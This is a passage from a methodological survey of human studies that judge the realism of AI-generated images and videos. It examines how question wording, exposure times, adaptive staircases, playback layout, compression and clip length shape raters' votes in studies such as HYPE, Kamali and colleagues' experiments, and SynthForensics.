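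The argument then assumes that workers follow the description and give the properties it names more weight than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but Dandi and colleagues gave all the workers on the sprite task the same text, so their data cannot confirm it. Some workers may have skimmed the description and judged the frames by their general look.

Finally, the models must have different strengths. If one model's sprites are better in every respect, the wording can change the margin but not the winner. Suppose model A would win 70% of the votes if everyone judged how clear the action is, but only 35% if everyone judged how steady the appearance is. If half of the votes depend on each criterion, A gets 52.5% and wins. If only 30% depend on the action, A gets 45.5% and loses. A loses whenever the share of votes that depend on the action is below about 43%, and a change of wording could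 plausibly move the share from half to below that level.

The argument is sound as a warning about what can happen, but weaker as a criticism of this particular result. The rival model, the Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder, keeps the part of its code that describes the character fixed for the whole clip, while RJVAE can vary everything from frame to frame. A rule that the appearance must not change should therefore favour the rival if it favours either model, yet RJVAE won 57.7% of the votes. The requirement of an identifiable action may have favoured RJVAE, but we can't check this because workers cast a single vote and gave no reasons.

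The description is also true of the original collection, where sprites do not change clothes halfway through a step, so the rule reflects more than the researchers' taste. Still, the result is best read as a preference under two stated criteria. Researchers who want to claim more could write the description before they see any output, or give half the workers a different description and check whether the same model wins.

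### What more specific wording changed

Otani and colleagues compared two wordings in a small pilot. They used 200 image-caption pairs from COCO Captions, a collection of photographs with written descriptions. Half of the images were the original photographs, and Stable Diffusion generated the other half from the captions. Workers rated each image on a five-point scale.

One version of the task asked about the image's general quality and used typical rating labels. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and used more precise labels. The researchers measured agreement between workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. More specific wording raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity, meaning how much an image looks like a real photograph, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption.

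These are large improvements, but the pilot changed the question and the labels together, so it cannot show which of them helped. For fidelity, it also switched from asking whether an image is good to asking whether it looks real, which people may find easier to agree on.

The mix of images may also have contributed. Alpha compares the disagreement over each image with the spread of scores across all of them. If a question leads people to score photographs and generated images differently, that spread widens and alpha rises, even if people disagree about each image as much as before. The later results fit this explanation. With the specific wording, Otani and colleagues obtained an alpha for fidelity of 0.41 on a set in which a fifth of the images were photographs, and 0.21 and 0.13 on two other sets with no photographs. They suggest that the 0.13 could be due to the difficult prompts in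 that set, some very long or misspelled, and that may well be part of the reason.

The pilot tested rating scales rather than pairs. A forced choice has no scale labels to improve, and strict raters do no harm because they must still pick one image, so some of the disagreement that better labels prevent would not arise. If the question is vague, two people can still pick different images for different reasons. Clearer wording would therefore probably help with pairs too, but the pilot does not show by how much.

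Even careful researchers find it hard to keep the wording consistent. The instructions for the main study defined a high-quality image as one that is hard to identify as real or AI-generated, a definition close to Kamali and colleagues'. But they also told workers to "Check the content of the AI-generated image", even though some of the images were photographs, so a worker who took this literally would think the image was AI-generated before judging its realism.

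### Two qualities, one vote

Zhang and colleagues, who developed a standard procedure for comparing generated videos, also write that loosely defined criteria lead raters to rely on general impressions. Yet their own question about video quality is "Which video is more realistic and aesthetically pleasing?", and raters can give only one answer. They define fidelity as how hard the video is to distinguish from actual footage, and aesthetic appeal in terms of qualities like colour, composition and lighting. But these definitions do not help a rater who finds one clip more realistic and the other more beautiful.

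That conflict is probably common. Kamali and colleagues collected advice on how to recognise generated images, and the signs included photoshoot-like perfection and overly cinematic scenes. The gloss that makes a clip more beautiful might therefore also make it look fake. A 50% result could mean that the two clips are equal in both beauty and realism, or that each is clearly better in one.

Asking two separate questions would avoid this but add one click per pair. Zhang and colleagues already ask separately about motion, consistency over time and how well the video matches its prompt. Their combined question is a reasonable measure of overall quality, as long as nobody reports the answers as a measure of realism. The sprite task had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because workers cast a single vote to judge both whether the action was clear and whether the appearance was steady.

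### Asking about texture alone

Researchers can narrow the question much further. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked 24 unpaid participants which of two images had the more realistic surface texture, such as fur, skin, foliage or fabric, and told them not to choose the sharper image. Both images in a pair showed the same kind of object, which made it harder to choose by subject. The images came from eight generators and two sets of real photographs. Each participant judged 200 pairs, for 4,800 judgements in total. Participants could declare a tie, so this was not strictly a 2AFC test.

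Before they started, participants practised on example pairs. They chose an answer for each, then saw the intended answer and a short explanation. One of the lessons was to "judge texture, not content".

The two sets of photographs ranked clearly above every generator. Participants found it harder to choose between generators. In 102 comparisons of DiT and StyleGAN-XL, they chose DiT 42 times, StyleGAN-XL 16 times and a tie 44 times. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the two halves' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.92, so people seem to have applied much the same standard.

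Participants did not always use the intended criterion. Several reported that they went by content when both images looked clearly fake and the texture did not decide between them. This supports the assumption that raters follow a description, but only up to a point. We don't know how much the practice round changed their choices, because no untrained group judged the same pairs.

The objection to the sprite description also applies to this training. Xu and colleagues had built an automatic measure of texture realism, also called TRIG, and wanted to test whether it agreed with people. They trained people to judge the same property they had designed the measure to detect. This is fair for testing a texture measure, but agreement then provides little evidence about realism in general. Across the eight generators and one set of photographs, the correlation between TRIG and the human ranking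 was −0.75. It is negative because a lower TRIG value means more realistic texture. The correlation for CMMD, an older measure that responds mainly to content, was −0.68, and the margins of error overlapped.

Xu and colleagues attribute CMMD's good result partly to the participants who fell back on judging content. Generators that are good at texture may also just tend to be good at content. As further evidence, they note that CMMD did badly on RAISE, the collection of realness scores from 0 to 100, whose raters, they say, judged realness independently of content.

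That description is hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and colleagues' own account of their data. They define realness by whether the scene is plausible, the objects are logically placed and the colours and textures look natural. They consider scene coherence more important than technical flaws. They wanted to separate realness from technical quality and from the text prompt, but content was central to it. The labels on the raters' scale, from "Bad" to "Excellent", fit either interpretation.

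## How long raters may look and how long they may take

Two people who agree on what "realistic" means can still pick different pictures if one has a second to look and the other has a minute. A badly distorted face is obvious at a glance, but slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket may take longer to notice. Many studies mention a time limit, which can mean a limit on how long raters see the images or on how long they have to answer.

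### What a time limit can limit

| Arrangement | What happens when the time is up |
|---|---|
| Exposure time | The item disappears, but the rater can still answer |
| Answer deadline | The rater can no longer answer, so the vote is missing or counts as wrong |
| Minimum viewing time | The rater can answer for the first time |
| Platform limit | The worker loses the whole task |
| No limit | Does not apply: the rater looks and answers at leisure |

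Only an exposure time directly controls how much raters can see. A deadline pressures raters to answer but may leave the picture in view. A minimum viewing time stops them from answering too soon but doesn't make them look. A study can combine several of these.

Dandi and colleagues allowed two minutes for a pair of videos, which was almost certainly a platform limit, Amazon's "Allotted Time". Such a limit is normally generous because it has to include time for reading the instructions and loading the page. If the page allowed replays, a worker could have watched both sub-second clips one after the other 60 times in two minutes, but few would have wanted to because the pay was three cents a pair.

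The limit is therefore a poor guide to how long workers looked. Dandi and colleagues do not mention whether the clips looped or whether workers could replay them. If each clip played only once, workers saw each face only for the length of the clip, which was less than a second. If the clips looped, workers could study them at leisure. RJGAN's 67.2% could be based on quick glances or close inspection, which can produce quite different results.

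### A score in milliseconds

The timed version of the *HYPE* benchmark (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) measures realism by how long people need to see an image before they can tell whether it is real. The untimed version, HYPE∞, instead counts how often people mislabel images.

Raters on Mechanical Turk saw one face at a time, and half of the faces were photographs. Each trial began with a countdown from three to one, at half a second per number. The face then appeared, for 500 milliseconds (ms) at the start of the test. Four noise masks followed for 30 ms each. These scrambled images prevent an afterimage and stop the brain from processing the face further. The rater answered "real" or "fake" and immediately learned whether the answer was correct.

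The program then shortened the exposure for raters who kept answering correctly and lengthened it after mistakes, within a range of 100 to 1,000 ms. Psychologists call this an adaptive staircase. Each rater completed three blocks of 150 images. The score is the exposure that occurred most often in each block, averaged over the three blocks and then over 30 raters. A higher score is better, because it means people needed longer to spot the fakes.

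| Generator | Faces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, with truncation | CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels | 439.3 ms |
| ProGAN | CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels | 363.7 ms |
| BEGAN and WGAN-GP | CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels | about 100 ms |
| StyleGAN, with truncation | FFHQ, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 363.2 ms |
| StyleGAN, without truncation | FFHQ, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 240.7 ms |

Truncation keeps a generator's random inputs close to the average, which gives better but less varied pictures. It added over 120 ms to StyleGAN's score on the FFHQ faces. The 95% confidence intervals for the scores with and without truncation overlapped by 2.7 ms, but the difference was statistically significant when tested directly (p = 0.02).

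StyleGAN's higher score on CelebA does not mean that it made better faces there. The pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, so raters had much less detail in which to find faults, and the photographs used for comparison were just as small. A score in milliseconds depends on the photographs and the size of the pictures, so it is not an absolute measurement.

BEGAN and WGAN-GP tied because both reached the bottom of the range. Raters recognised their faces as fake so easily that the exposure soon fell to 100 ms and stayed there. The untimed test, however, separated the two. Zhou and colleagues did not go below 100 ms because of limits on how quickly a web browser can draw an image. An ordinary screen redraws 60 times a second, or about every 17 ms, so it cannot show a mask for exactly 30 ms or change an exposure by exactly 10 ms. The scores are therefore reported to more decimal places than the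 equipment's timing can support.

A much shorter minimum exposure time might not have helped. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021), which describes the same experiments, cites research showing that people need about 150 ms of attention to interpret an image and 120 ms to respond to a face. At 50 ms, the test would partly measure whether people had seen a face at all.

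The timed test also took each rater about an hour, compared with ten minutes for the untimed test, so scoring one model cost about $360 instead of $60. The two tests ranked the models in the same order apart from the tie at the bottom, and Zhou and colleagues used only the cheaper, untimed test when they moved from faces to other objects.

### Where the staircase settles

To interpret a score of 363 ms, one needs to know how accurate people were at that exposure, and this depends on the size of the steps. Suppose a rater answers correctly with probability p, each correct answer shortens the exposure by D, and each wrong answer lengthens it by U. The exposure stays level on average when:

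p × D = (1 − p) × U, which gives p = U / (U + D)

Raters whose accuracy is above the balance point get shorter exposures, which make the task harder, and raters below it get longer ones. If exposures shorten and lengthen in equal steps, the balance point is 50% accuracy, which is no use for a real-or-fake question because people can reach it by guessing.

One solution is to make the steps unequal. Williams, Yüksel and colleagues (2018) did this in *Modality differences in timing and the filled-duration illusion*, which tested how well people could tell which of two sounds, vibrations or lights lasted longer. A correct answer made the task harder by one step and a mistake made it easier by three, so the difficulty settled where people answered correctly 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the time.

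The other solution is to make the task harder only after several correct answers in a row. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software toolbox for hearing tests, describes the version that requires two. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the chance of two in a row is p². Harder and easier steps balance when p² is one half, so p is 70.7%. With three in a row, p³ must be one half, so p is 79.4%.

Zhou and colleagues report that exposures rose in steps of 10 ms and fell in steps of 30 ms. They call this a "3-up/1-down" staircase and give its theoretical accuracy as 75%. The formulas show that these statements do not fit together:

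| Interpretation | Accuracy at which the exposure settles |
|---|---|
| Down 30 ms after every correct answer, up 10 ms after a mistake | 25% |
| Down 30 ms after three correct answers in a row, up 10 ms after a mistake | 63% |
| Down 10 ms after every correct answer, up 30 ms after a mistake | 75% |

The study cannot have shortened the exposure by 30 ms after every correct answer. Even for someone who guessed every time, the exposure would then have dropped by an average of 10 ms per image, from 500 ms to the 100 ms floor in about 40 images, so every model would have scored close to 100 ms. The paper probably has the two step sizes the wrong way round. The terms are easy to confuse because "up" has to mean a harder trial in Williams and colleagues' formula, while a longer exposure in HYPE makes the trial easier.

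A score of 363 ms could be the exposure at which people are right 75% of the time or only 63% of the time. The ranking of the models does not depend on which it is, because the same rule presumably applied to all of them. In either case, accuracy should decline gradually towards 50% as the exposure gets shorter, although Zhou and colleagues write that a score of 500 ms means people can distinguish the images at 500 ms or longer but not below.

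StyleGAN's 439.3 ms on CelebA is also hard to reconcile with the untimed test, in which a separate group of raters mislabelled 50.7% of the images, no better than guessing. Under the 75% rule, raters who were guessing should have pushed the exposure up to 1,000 ms. Perhaps the raters in the timed test learned to spot the fakes, since they saw 450 images and were told after each one whether they were right. If so, the score partly reflects training that ordinary viewers would not have had.

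### Pairs shown briefly

Researchers cannot use a staircase to compare two models directly, because it needs right and wrong answers. They can still vary how long each pair is shown and measure how the preference score changes. *Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks* reports such a test on street scenes that its model, CRN, generated from maps labelling each area as road, car, building and so on. Workers compared CRN's images with photographs and with the output of Pix2pix, the generator introduced in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Each pair appeared for a randomly chosen time between an eighth of a second and eight seconds.

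| Exposure | Photograph preferred to Pix2pix | CRN preferred to Pix2pix | Photograph preferred to CRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 72.5% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| 1/4 second | 85.0% | 84.0% | 57.4% |
| 1/2 second | 95.1% | 87.4% | 64.2% |

At the shortest exposure, workers judged CRN's pictures practically as realistic as photographs, but by half a second they chose the photograph nearly two times out of three. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had tested only the shortest exposure. The gap between photographs and Pix2pix also grew, from 0.85 to 2.34 standard deviations in the units of Thurstone's formula, with less than half a second of extra viewing time.

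Very short exposures also limit where people can look when two pictures are side by side. People take roughly a fifth of a second to start moving their eyes, so in an eighth of a second workers could look directly at one picture at most. They had to judge the other from the corner of their eye, where they couldn't see fine detail.

Workers still preferred CRN to Pix2pix at longer exposures. CRN's preference score rose above 90%, and it reached 96.9% in a separate test with no time limit. But all the pictures measured only 200 by 400 pixels, while CRN can produce 1,024 by 2,048, so some of its smaller faults may have been invisible however long workers looked.

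For video, exposure time also determines how much of the clip people see. Tesfaldet, Brubaker and Derpanis (2017), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Dynamic Texture Synthesis*, generated moving textures such as water, fire and waving plants, and asked 200 workers to compare each with the real clip it imitated. The two clips in a pair appeared one after the other for the same length of time, chosen at random from seven values between 0.3 and 4.8 seconds. A dot flashed beforehand to show workers where to look, and they could answer only after seeing both clips. Three warm-up pairs introduced them to short, medium and long exposures.

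Workers identified the real texture 66.1% of the time after viewing the clips for 0.3 seconds, and 79.6% after 1.2 seconds or more. Accuracy stayed roughly level beyond 1.2 seconds. Each clip had 12 frames and ran at ten frames a second, so it lasted 1.2 seconds. Workers saw only three frames in 0.3 seconds, and with more than 1.2 seconds they presumably saw the same 12 frames again.

This could mean that people need to see a whole clip once and gain little from repeats, or that a second or so is enough to judge a simple texture, whatever the length of the clip. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because all the clips were equally long. Accuracy also varied widely between textures. Over all exposures, workers were right 98.9% of the time about a rippling flag but only 53.8% of the time about one of the water textures. More time could hardly have improved the result for the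 flag, and it may not have helped with the water either if there was no visible difference to find.

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a single exposure of 1.6 seconds. They had altered generated images to make them more or less memorable, and checked whether the changes made them look less real. Workers saw a generated image next to a photograph of the same kind of object, and pressed a key to identify the fake after both had disappeared. The changes had no detectable effect on how often workers identified the fake.

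The 1.6 seconds covered both pictures, so a worker who divided the time evenly had about 0.8 seconds for each. Tesfaldet and colleagues showed each texture separately for the full exposure time, so 1.6 seconds in their design would have given workers twice as long per item. Papers that report an exposure time should therefore also state whether the two items appeared together.

A brief exposure suited Goetschalckx and colleagues' question because their memory test showed each image for only 0.6 seconds. A flaw that takes ten seconds to find could hardly have affected the results. Their finding does not show that the altered images would look equally real under longer inspection.

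### What extra seconds do

Kamali and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on exposure time. After participants had judged five images, the website randomly limited the display of each image to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Participants were told how long they would have, then clicked a button to reveal the image and start the countdown. The results come from the main phase, in which 37,568 volunteers gave 539,749 answers.

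Participants correctly identified 72% of generated images after 1 second, 77% after 5, 80% after 10, 82% after 20, and about 82% with unlimited time. The fooling rate, or the share of generated images that passed as real, therefore fell from 28% at 1 second to 18% at 20, a drop of more than a third with the same generators. The one-second fooling rates in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* might also have been lower if workers had been able to look for longer.

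Accuracy on photographs rose from 72% to 77% between 1 and 5 seconds and then levelled off. The plateau makes sense because a closer look can reveal a fault that proves an image is fake, but will find hardly anything that proves a photograph is real. People did not reject more photographs when given more time, so they were not simply becoming more suspicious. Their d′ rose from about 1.17 at 1 second to 1.48 at 5 seconds and 1.65 at 20.

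The website assigned viewing times at random, so each time had a similar mix of easy and hard images and of skilled and unskilled participants. The differences in accuracy can therefore be attributed to the time limit. That effect includes the effect of knowing the limit in advance, however, since people who know they have only one second may concentrate harder than those who expect 20.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other studies. Kamali and colleagues left out images that participants identified more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 generated images and four photographs. People probably recognise most such images within a second, so extra time would make less difference with a generator's unfiltered output. The participants were also volunteers testing themselves, whereas paid workers given 20 seconds may answer after two and move on.

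Longer viewing helped much more than average on some images. Accuracy on one rose from 44% at 1 second to 82% at 20 seconds, and on another from 27% to 70%. Most people took these two images for real at a glance but recognised them as generated after a longer look.

The paper also reports that participants did worse than chance on 43% of generated images at 1 second, compared with 17% at 20 seconds. The average accuracies are safer to rely on than these figures, because the 43% is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy of 72%. Even if participants had scored 50% on all of those images, they would have needed nearly 89% on the rest, although the researchers had removed the easiest images. Elsewhere the paper describes the 43% as the share of images that people misclassified at rates consistent with guessing, which is a different measure.

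How much a longer look helps also depends on the kind of fault. Among images that people found fairly difficult, accuracy at 1 second was 55% for those with objects that could not work, such as a misshapen tennis racket, 59% for those with impossible anatomy, and 60% for those with stylistic flaws such as plastic-looking skin. With unlimited time, the reported improvement was 18% for faulty objects and 11% for each of the others. If these are percentage points, faulty objects went from the hardest to catch to slightly the easiest, at 73% compared with 70% for anatomy and 71% for stylistic flaws.

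Exposure time, like the wording of the question, could decide which model wins a comparison. Suppose one generator produces plastic-looking skin and another produces good skin but faulty background objects. With a one-second exposure, the second would tend to do better because many workers would miss the faulty objects. With longer exposures, its advantage would shrink and might disappear.

### When raters set their own pace

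Many studies record how long people took to answer, but these times can mislead as evidence about the effect of looking longer. An experiment by de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, illustrates why. They showed 255 engineering students pairs of cars or buildings, each with one photograph and one image generated by Midjourney, and asked them to find the generated one as quickly as possible. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and the students had to answer within that time.

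Some of the cars and buildings were ordinary and others looked futuristic. When the fake was futuristic and the photograph ordinary, students were right 91.3% of the time and took 1,935 ms on average. When the fake was ordinary and the photograph futuristic, they were right only 55.4% of the time and took 2,449 ms. The slower answers were much less accurate, which is the opposite of what one might expect from Kamali and colleagues' results.

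The students tended to assume that futuristic designs were artificial. When this assumption gave the right answer, the choice was quick and easy. When the photograph was the futuristic one, the assumption conflicted with whatever other clues they noticed, which probably made them slower and less accurate. The difficulty of the pair affected both time and accuracy, so the link between slower choices and lower accuracy does not show that looking longer made the students worse.

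To measure that, the researchers would have had to set the time themselves, for example by giving some students two seconds and others five for the same pairs. The same problem would arise if Dandi and colleagues had recorded how long workers spent on each pair of faces. A worker might have taken a long time because they were being careful, but equally because the two clips were hard to separate or because they had taken a break.

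Researchers who set a deadline must also decide how to treat missing answers. The students missed the deadline in 2.39% of trials, and de Winter and colleagues counted these as wrong. Leaving them out would raise the overall accuracy from 73.3% to about 75.1%. The difference is small here but would grow with a tighter deadline. In a model-versus-model test, a missed pair drops out. If raters run out of time mostly on close pairs, this has the same effect as discarding ties.

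The students' eye movements are another reason to randomise which picture goes on which side. They usually looked at the left-hand picture first, and in about a tenth of trials they were already looking at that side when the pictures appeared. With a very short exposure, they would often see only the left-hand picture clearly.

### Choosing an exposure

A short exposure tests whether a picture convinces people at a glance. People can take in the general content of an image very quickly. In a separate experiment, Krishna and colleagues showed workers a stream of images for 100 ms each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a dog. The combined key presses of five workers were as precise as the answers of three workers who took 1.7 seconds per image. The results for CRN suggest that 100 ms, though long enough to recognise a dog, is too short to judge how well a generator has drawn one.

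A test that shows each picture only briefly is useful if people will only glance at the picture in practice. Kamali and colleagues give the examples of scrolling quickly through social media and driving past a billboard. Such a test is weak evidence that people cannot tell generated images from photographs, because many of them might notice the difference if they could look for a few more seconds.

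A long exposure tests whether a picture still looks real under close inspection, which is the more relevant question for a photograph offered as evidence or a film shot that viewers will see many times. This test is also harder for a generator to pass, provided raters use the time. People allowed 20 seconds may look for less, and an untimed study with hurried workers may in effect test short exposures. Researchers can report how long workers typically took, but they cannot tell from those times whether looking longer would have changed the votes.

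Studies that compare two models can avoid relying on a single exposure time by choosing the time at random for each pair, as in the CRN study, but each exposure time then gets fewer votes. Dandi and colleagues' 640 votes, divided among five exposure times, would leave 128 for each. That would be enough to detect a jump like the one from 72.5% to 95.1%, but a change of a few percentage points could easily be noise.

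## Comparing video clips and animations

A fault in a video may disappear before a rater notices it, unlike one in a still image. At 24 frames a second, three bad frames last an eighth of a second. In the test of CRN's street scenes, workers who saw the pictures for only that long, the shortest exposure tested, could hardly tell the generated ones from photographs.

A video can also fail when every frame looks fine, because the fault can be in the order of events. *Event-Driven Video Generation* describes generated videos in which a chair keeps moving after someone has stopped pulling it, a book ends up on a stack without anyone putting it there, and a plate starts to move before a hand touches it.

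### Where people look

Faults in motion are easy to miss if they happen away from the main action. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people who watched five-second clips once each. Half of the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the rest. In the first part of the study, people only had to describe what happened in each clip, and in the second they had to decide whether it was generated.

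In one generated clip, a burning stick on a rotating apparatus bursts a balloon, and the stick becomes two sticks along the way. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for fakes spread their attention more widely and looked more at the stick. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who thought this clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture. These two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often people miss faults because they are looking elsewhere.

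Participants also described how they recognised generated clips. Shi and colleagues classed 25 participants as using logic, meaning that they looked for breaches of physics or unstable objects. The other 15 relied on intuition and mentioned artificial-looking textures or scenes that looked "too perfect". Such textures can be visible in a still picture, but people usually need to see movement to notice breaches of physics.

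A second viewing changes where people look. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, showed 40 people each clip twice before asking them to judge it. In a generated clip of juice pouring from a dispenser, people watched the stream on the first viewing. On the second, they looked more at the level of the liquid, which stayed the same while the juice poured out. The study also compared people's gaze with the predictions of a program that estimates which parts of a video attract attention. The correlation fell from 0.60 on the first viewing to 0.55 on the second for generated clips, and from 0.59 to 0.53 for real ones.

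People were right 78.4% of the time after two viewings, compared with 66.4% in the single-viewing study. Part of this difference comes from the professional stock footage in the single-viewing study, on which people were right only 62.0% of the time. They were right 70.8% of the time on that study's physics scenes, which came from the same collection as those in the two-viewing study. The remaining gap of about eight points may be due to the second viewing, but the studies also had different participants and some different scenes.

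### Playing two clips

In a paired test, raters must also divide their attention between the clips. In the two-viewing study, people's eyes typically rested on about 12 spots during a five-second clip. If the same is true when two clips play side by side, each gets about six. A rater looking at the left-hand clip could miss an object vanishing from the right-hand one.

Playing the clips one after the other, as Tesfaldet and colleagues did with their moving textures, lets the rater give each clip full attention. However, the rater must compare the second clip with a memory of the first, and may favour one position in the order. This arrangement probably suits judgements of whether an event unfolds properly. Small differences in sharpness or flicker are easier to judge side by side.

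If both clips show the same scene, playing them in sync lets raters compare the same moment in each. Otherwise, one clip may show a difficult movement while the other shows a person standing still. Clips of different lengths also fall out of sync when they loop. A four-second and a six-second clip that start together will not start together again for 12 seconds. Synchronising matters less when the clips show unrelated scenes, as in Dandi and colleagues' face videos, because they have no shared moments to compare.

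Looping gives raters another chance to catch a brief fault, but it adds a jump wherever the last frame does not match the first. The jump is much easier to see in a clip of someone walking across a room than in one where almost nothing moves. Raters who dislike the jump may prefer the model that generates less movement. A short blank screen between repeats would make it clearer that the jump is not part of the clip.

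### Sound, size, compression and length

Sound is hard to compare fairly because raters can't usefully listen to two soundtracks at once, and some generators produce no sound. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,445 generated videos of people from eight generators, two of which were built to produce sound as well as pictures. A test that played these clips with sound could pair a talking person with a silent one, and raters might choose the talking person because of the voice. Muting both clips avoids this but also hides faults such as speech that doesn't match the lips. Researchers who want to test sound can play the clips in turn or ask about it separately, as *AVGen-Bench* does for voices.

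A small player hides texture faults such as rough skin or smeared hair, but viewers can still see motion faults such as a plate that moves by itself. A small display should therefore help a model with poor textures and good motion. Enlarging the player does not reveal detail that the video lacks. For example, the clips in *Event-Driven Video Generation* had a base resolution of 256 by 256 pixels before the researchers enlarged them to 720p.

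Aspect ratio matters too. About a fifth of the SynthForensics clips are in portrait format. If a page shows a portrait (9:16) clip at the same height as a widescreen (16:9) one, the portrait clip covers less than a third as much area.

Compression can make a clip look worse while hiding its other faults. Leotta and colleagues released each clip in four versions and scored them all with automatic measures. In clips generated from text, heavy compression lowered the image-quality scores of all eight generators but raised their scores for human anatomy, in one case from 0.861 to 0.945. Compression probably blurred the anatomical faults until the automatic measure no longer detected them, and raters may miss them as well.

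Both clips in a pair should therefore have similar compression, which is hard to arrange when one comes from another collection. Leotta and colleagues used uncompressed versions of their own clips and the least compressed version available from each of the other collections. Some of those clips may still have been more compressed than the SynthForensics clips, which could explain part of the lead that raters gave SynthForensics.

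Clip length determines which faults have time to occur. The clips in *Event-Driven Video Generation* last just over five seconds, long enough to show an object being put down and then drifting when it should be at rest. Dandi and colleagues' face videos last less than a second, so they could hardly have shown this fault. If researchers trim one model's clips to match a rival's shorter ones, they help the first model if its output gets worse over time.

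### Frames in a row

Dandi and colleagues laid out the frames of their sprites in a row because the hand movements were slight. Workers can compare the first frame with the last for as long as they like, so they can easily spot a character whose trousers change colour. They can also follow a small movement step by step. A row therefore suits both criteria in the task description, an identifiable action and a constant appearance.

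Showing a clip's frames in a row removes everything that depends on timing. If a character shifted slightly to the left and back again in alternate frames, it would tremble when the clip played, but workers looking at the row would probably not notice. They also could not tell whether a slash was too slow or a walk jerky. Conversely, workers who study a row may object to a small change of shade that nobody would see when the clip played at normal speed.

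The 57.7% for RJVAE is therefore evidence that workers preferred its sequences of pictures, which is slightly different from finding its animations more realistic. The two are probably related, since a character that changes clothes halfway through is wrong in either format. Dandi and colleagues did not test a moving version, so we don't know whether workers would have preferred RJVAE there too.

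A larger animation played slowly in a loop would have kept the trembling visible and made the hand movements easier to follow, though it would have changed their speed. Another option was to show half the workers the row and the other half the moving clip. If both groups favoured the same model, the layout would matter much less.

### A study of restored film

*AbsoluteDegradation*, a study of how to train programs that restore old film, documents its playback choices unusually well. Such programs learn from pairs of damaged and clean clips, but clean versions of most damaged old films no longer exist, so researchers add scratches, grain and shaking to modern footage by computer. The study introduces a new way of adding this damage and compares it with an older one from *Bringing Old Films Back to Life*. The researchers trained six restoration models twice, once with each kind of artificial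 damage, and applied them to real films from 1896 to 1918.

For each of the six models and 29 film clips, raters saw the two restorations side by side, with the damaged original above them. All three played in sync in one looping player. The researchers chose the sides at random and gave the files names that did not identify the method. The answer buttons unlocked after one full seven-second loop, and raters could not declare a tie.

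Raters were told to use a laptop, desktop or tablet because a phone's screen is too small for fine details. They were also told to set the brightness to at least 80% and let the video load in high resolution. Each person judged 15 clips, two or three from each model. The 93 raters completed 1,395 trials, about eight votes for each of the 174 pairs.

| Restoration model | Votes | Preference score of the new training method |
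|---|---|---|
| BasicVSR++ | 237 | 89.9% |
| Shift-Net | 228 | 71.5% |
| RVRT | 229 | 59.8% |
| DeepRemaster | 234 | 56.8% |
| MambaOFR | 231 | 55.8% |
| RTN | 236 | 54.2% |
| All | 1,395 | 64.7% |

The new method won with every model, though the last two margins were too small to be statistically significant. The 64.7% average combines very different results, and without BasicVSR++ it would be about 59.5%.

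Playing the clips in sync worked well here because both restorations came from the same footage. Every movement happened at the same time in each, and the jump at the end of the loop was the same for both. If only one version flickered, the difference was easy to see. The original let raters check whether a restoration had removed a scratch or part of the scene, but it was also a third clip to watch. At the rate found in the two-viewing study, people can look at about 17 spots in seven seconds, or fewer than six per clip.

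Most raters probably watched more than one loop. Those recruited through Prolific took a median of six and a half minutes, or 26 seconds per pair, including time spent on the instructions. That is enough for at most three full loops.

The question was "Which repair looks better?", and the instructions listed four things to consider: sharpness and detail, visual artefacts, smoothness over time, and overall realism. Each vote covered all four, so the result does not measure realism alone. Zhang and colleagues' question similarly combined realism and beauty in a single vote.

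According to *AbsoluteDegradation*, the older method tended to over-sharpen edges, so the instructions' emphasis on crisp edges might have helped it if raters mistook those edges for real detail. The new method still won, which makes it less likely that the instructions determined the winner, though they could still have changed the margin.

The researchers had good reason to use pairs instead of scores, because nobody has a clean version of these films. A score out of five would largely reflect each rater's own idea of how old film should look. In a paired test, each rater applies that idea to both versions.

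### One question or several

Leotta and colleagues asked raters three questions about every pair: which video had better overall quality, which appeared more realistic, and which could be a fake. Raters could answer "equal" to the first two, so this was not strictly a 2AFC test. For the third, they could also answer "both" or "neither". The clips appeared side by side, and the buttons stayed locked until five seconds after both had played in full.

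Each session contained 35 pairs, from a pool of 110. Most paired a SynthForensics clip with one from another collection of generated videos, and raters preferred SynthForensics in 71.5% of these judgements for quality and 76.5% for realism. The two questions look almost interchangeable here. The answers differed more when the other clip was real:

| Source of the real clip | Question | Preferred generated | Equal | Preferred real |
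|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Quality | 31.2% | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| FaceForensics++ | Realism | 20.8% | 37.2% | 41.9% |
| DFD | Quality | 23.0% | 35.7% | 41.2% |
| DFD | Realism | 26.8% | 36.8% | 36.4% |

FaceForensics++ contains compressed videos from YouTube. Its real clips were barely ahead of the generated ones on quality but got twice as many votes for realism. People may recognise a slightly blurry YouTube video as real without thinking it looks good. DFD clips were recorded in a laboratory and score higher on an automatic measure of face quality. The real ones had a larger lead on quality than on realism. A single question about which clip looked better would have hidden this reversal. But the study used only five pairs from each source, so a few unusual clips could have produced it.

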